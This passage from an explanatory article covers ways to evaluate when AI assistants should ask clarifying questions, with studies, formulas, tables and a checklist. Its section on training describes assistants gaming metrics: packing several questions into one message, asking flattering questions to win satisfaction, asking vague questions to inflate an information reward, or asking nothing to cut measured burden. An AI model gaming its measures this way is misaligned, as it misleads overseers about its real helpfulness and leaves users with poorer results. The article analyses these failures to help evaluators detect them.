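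The weights also vary from study to study. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) applied the method to two experiments on a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. The two resulting formulas for satisfaction had no predictor in common, perhaps partly because a person managed the conversation in the first experiment and software managed it in the second. Walker and colleagues had themselves advised caution about applying one system's weights to another.

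In the second experiment, users were less satisfied when a larger share of the system's turns checked earlier information. Checking may annoy people, or systems may check more when a conversation is already going badly. Either could produce the same regression weight, so an evaluator shouldn't use the weight to estimate how another question would affect satisfaction.

PARADISE is therefore useful for finding out what users notice, but it shouldn't be used to decide which assistant is better. The table and the curve are safer as the main report, with a single score for readers who can choose how to weigh the measures against each other.

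### Who gains and who loses

These methods usually start from averages. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), experiments showed that PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users. This matters for clarifying questions because an assistant that doesn't ask has to guess, and the best guess is usually what most people want.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this with a simple mathematical model. A task leaves open n yes/no preferences, such as whether to include museums. Users belong to one of two types with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability p of differing from the user's type. The assistant knows how common the types are but not which type the user is. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is:

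U = n − k − B

Answering a question therefore costs as much as getting one detail wrong. Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users are of the common type, and each preference has a 5% chance of differing from the type. The model then gives these expected utilities:

| | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Common type (90% of users) | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Unusual type (10% of users) | 0.5 | 8.1 |
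| Average | 8.6 | 8.1 |

The question helps unusual users, for whom the assistant otherwise gets almost everything wrong, but an evaluator who looks only at the average would conclude that it does harm. The common type loses 1.4 points. One point is the burden of answering, and the other 0.4 comes from users whose one untypical preference leads the assistant to misjudge all their other tastes.

This is the main result of the paper. An assistant that maximises average utility should often ask nothing when the unusual group is small, and that group then gets poor results. To give more weight to people who do badly, Park and colleagues use a standard measure of welfare:

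W = E[Σ U^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The sum is over users. At γ = 0 this is ordinary total utility, and a higher γ gives more weight to the worst-off. When tastes within each type are fairly uniform, the best number of questions rises with γ at first. It later falls because each question takes a full point from every user, while a few very untypical users may still get nearly everything wrong.

Park and colleagues then tested the idea on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, revealed some of these preferences to a program, and had it guess the others. Each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions was best for average utility, nine at γ = 5, and all ten at γ = 10. The data are real, but nobody answered any questions, and the researchers chose the penalty for each question. They also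 applied the same penalty to everyone, although a question is probably harder work for someone typing on a phone in a second language.

The averages for M and L could hide the same pattern. Suppose 80% of people have common tastes, and L gives 95% of them a right plan while M gives 94%. Among the other 20%, L gets 80% right and M gets 94%. The overall figures are still 92% for L and 94% for M, but the overall break-even of 1.8 points per minute applies to neither group. People with common tastes do slightly worse with M and also spend more time, so L is better for them whatever value they put on a minute. If people with unusual tastes spend the same extra 1.1 minutes, M is better for them unless they value a minute at more than 12.7 points.

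To find such differences, an evaluator can survey people's preferences before the study and measure how far each person's answers are from the most common ones. The preregistered plan should define the groups.

### Users who want different amounts of asking

People with the same tastes may still differ in how many questions they will accept. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (Wang and Ai, 2021) gives its simulated users two limits, one on how many questions they will answer in total and one on how many bad questions they will tolerate. A user who reaches either limit leaves, and the conversation counts as a failure. An evaluator can vary both limits to find out which users an assistant would lose.

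If users differ this much, the best assistant may be one that adjusts. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to follow a stated cost. The prompt gives the model a price α for each question and a price β for each word of the final answer. The model can answer directly, give answers for several interpretations, or ask one question first. Its reward is:

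Reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the answer

In training, a second model simulated the user and was given the intended meaning. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the possible meanings. The model then learned from the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging across meanings kept the researchers from choosing a sequence that earned a high reward only through a lucky guess.

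The table shows how often three models asked for clarification on a set of general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so a loss of 20 points is large.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (Gemma 2 9B) | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

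The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, and it also responded sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, asked more questions when the penalty was higher. A company that lets users set how often its assistant asks questions should therefore check that a lower setting leads to fewer questions.

Even the trained model was better at asking the right number of questions than at choosing when to ask. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, it made only 45% of the changes that would have been best for individual requests, and about half of the changes it made were right. On questions about financial documents, both figures were around 60%. An evaluator should therefore test each setting on individual requests as well as overall.

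Berant and colleagues set the penalties themselves and left it to later work to infer them from users' behaviour. Inferring them may be the hardest part, because a user who skips a question might find all questions annoying or only that one.

### Training an assistant on the measure

A measure that works well for comparing assistants may stop working once developers train an assistant to score well on it, because the assistant can learn to raise its score without helping users more.

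If the measure is the number of messages with questions, the assistant can learn to put several questions into one message. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues did this more often under a tight limit, even without training. Evaluators can check for this by counting individual questions and timing users' replies.

If an assistant is judged by user satisfaction, it can learn to ask flattering questions, such as "You clearly know good food. Should the plan reflect that?" The user enjoys answering, but the reply is useless. To detect this, an evaluator can run the task again with the user's reply removed and have people who didn't see the conversation compare the two results. If they judge the results equally good, the question didn't help.

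*InfoPO* (2026) turns a similar comparison into a training reward. It measures how much more likely the assistant's next action becomes because of the reply:

Reward = log P(next action, given the reply) − log P(next action, without the reply)

If the assistant had a 10% chance of booking a table for six before the user's reply and an 80% chance afterwards, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. The reward for a flattering question would be almost zero. But an assistant can game this reward too, by asking vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?" that draw long replies and change its next action without supplying the important missing details.

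The full method limits this with a gate that reduces the weight of the reward when some attempts at a task are clearly more successful than others. With the gate, among the 10% of turns with the highest rewards, 12% were vague questions and 59% were questions about a specific missing detail. Without it, the shares were 31% and 32%, and conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5. An evaluator can check for the same problem by comparing vague and specific questions that lead to responses of similar length.

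An assistant judged only on how much its questions burden users does best by asking nothing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests with three GPT models, a strict filter on questions cut the measured burden by 87%, but the task score fell from 58.9 to 44.8. To catch this, evaluators should report the outcome next to the burden, include tasks that nobody could complete correctly without asking, and count the important details that the assistant never learned.

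If an assistant is measured by the share of its questions that users can answer, it can score well by asking only easy ones, such as which version of a program the user has. *Asking What Matters* guards against this with a training reward that gives equal weight to four properties: questions should not repeat what the request already says, should not be generic or overlap with each other, should be answerable, and should concern the kinds of information that most affect success. An evaluator can also weight each missing detail by how much it changes the outcome, so that five trivial answers don't make up for one important omission.

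Developers can train on these checks too, so passing them once isn't enough. It is safest to keep at least one measure out of training, ideally a study in which real users deal with planted faults.

### A checklist for claims that asking helps

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The comparator | The other assistant guesses silently, and users have no chance to correct it |
| Who answered the questions | Simulated users who have every fact ready and never leave |
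| Effort | A count of messages, with no times or ratings from people who had to reply |
| Interruptions | A test in a live chat used to support claims about background agents |
| Clear requests | Every test request has something missing, so needless questions can't show up |
| Who counts in the results | Only people who answered, without those who skipped the question or left |
| Ratings | Different items for the two groups, or items such as "Did the questions help?" |
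| Reliance | Only correct answers, or one acceptance rate for correct and faulty answers together |
| The trade-off | A single score with no break-even point, or a break-even point with no interval |
| Differences between people | Only an average, although some users have unusual needs or little patience |
| Training | The developers trained the assistant on the same measure or judge that they report |

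The faults in the first, sixth and eighth rows deserve the most attention because each can make a harmful question look helpful. A weak measure of effort matters less when the gain in outcome is large and the questions would still be worthwhile if they took far more effort than users would plausibly spend.
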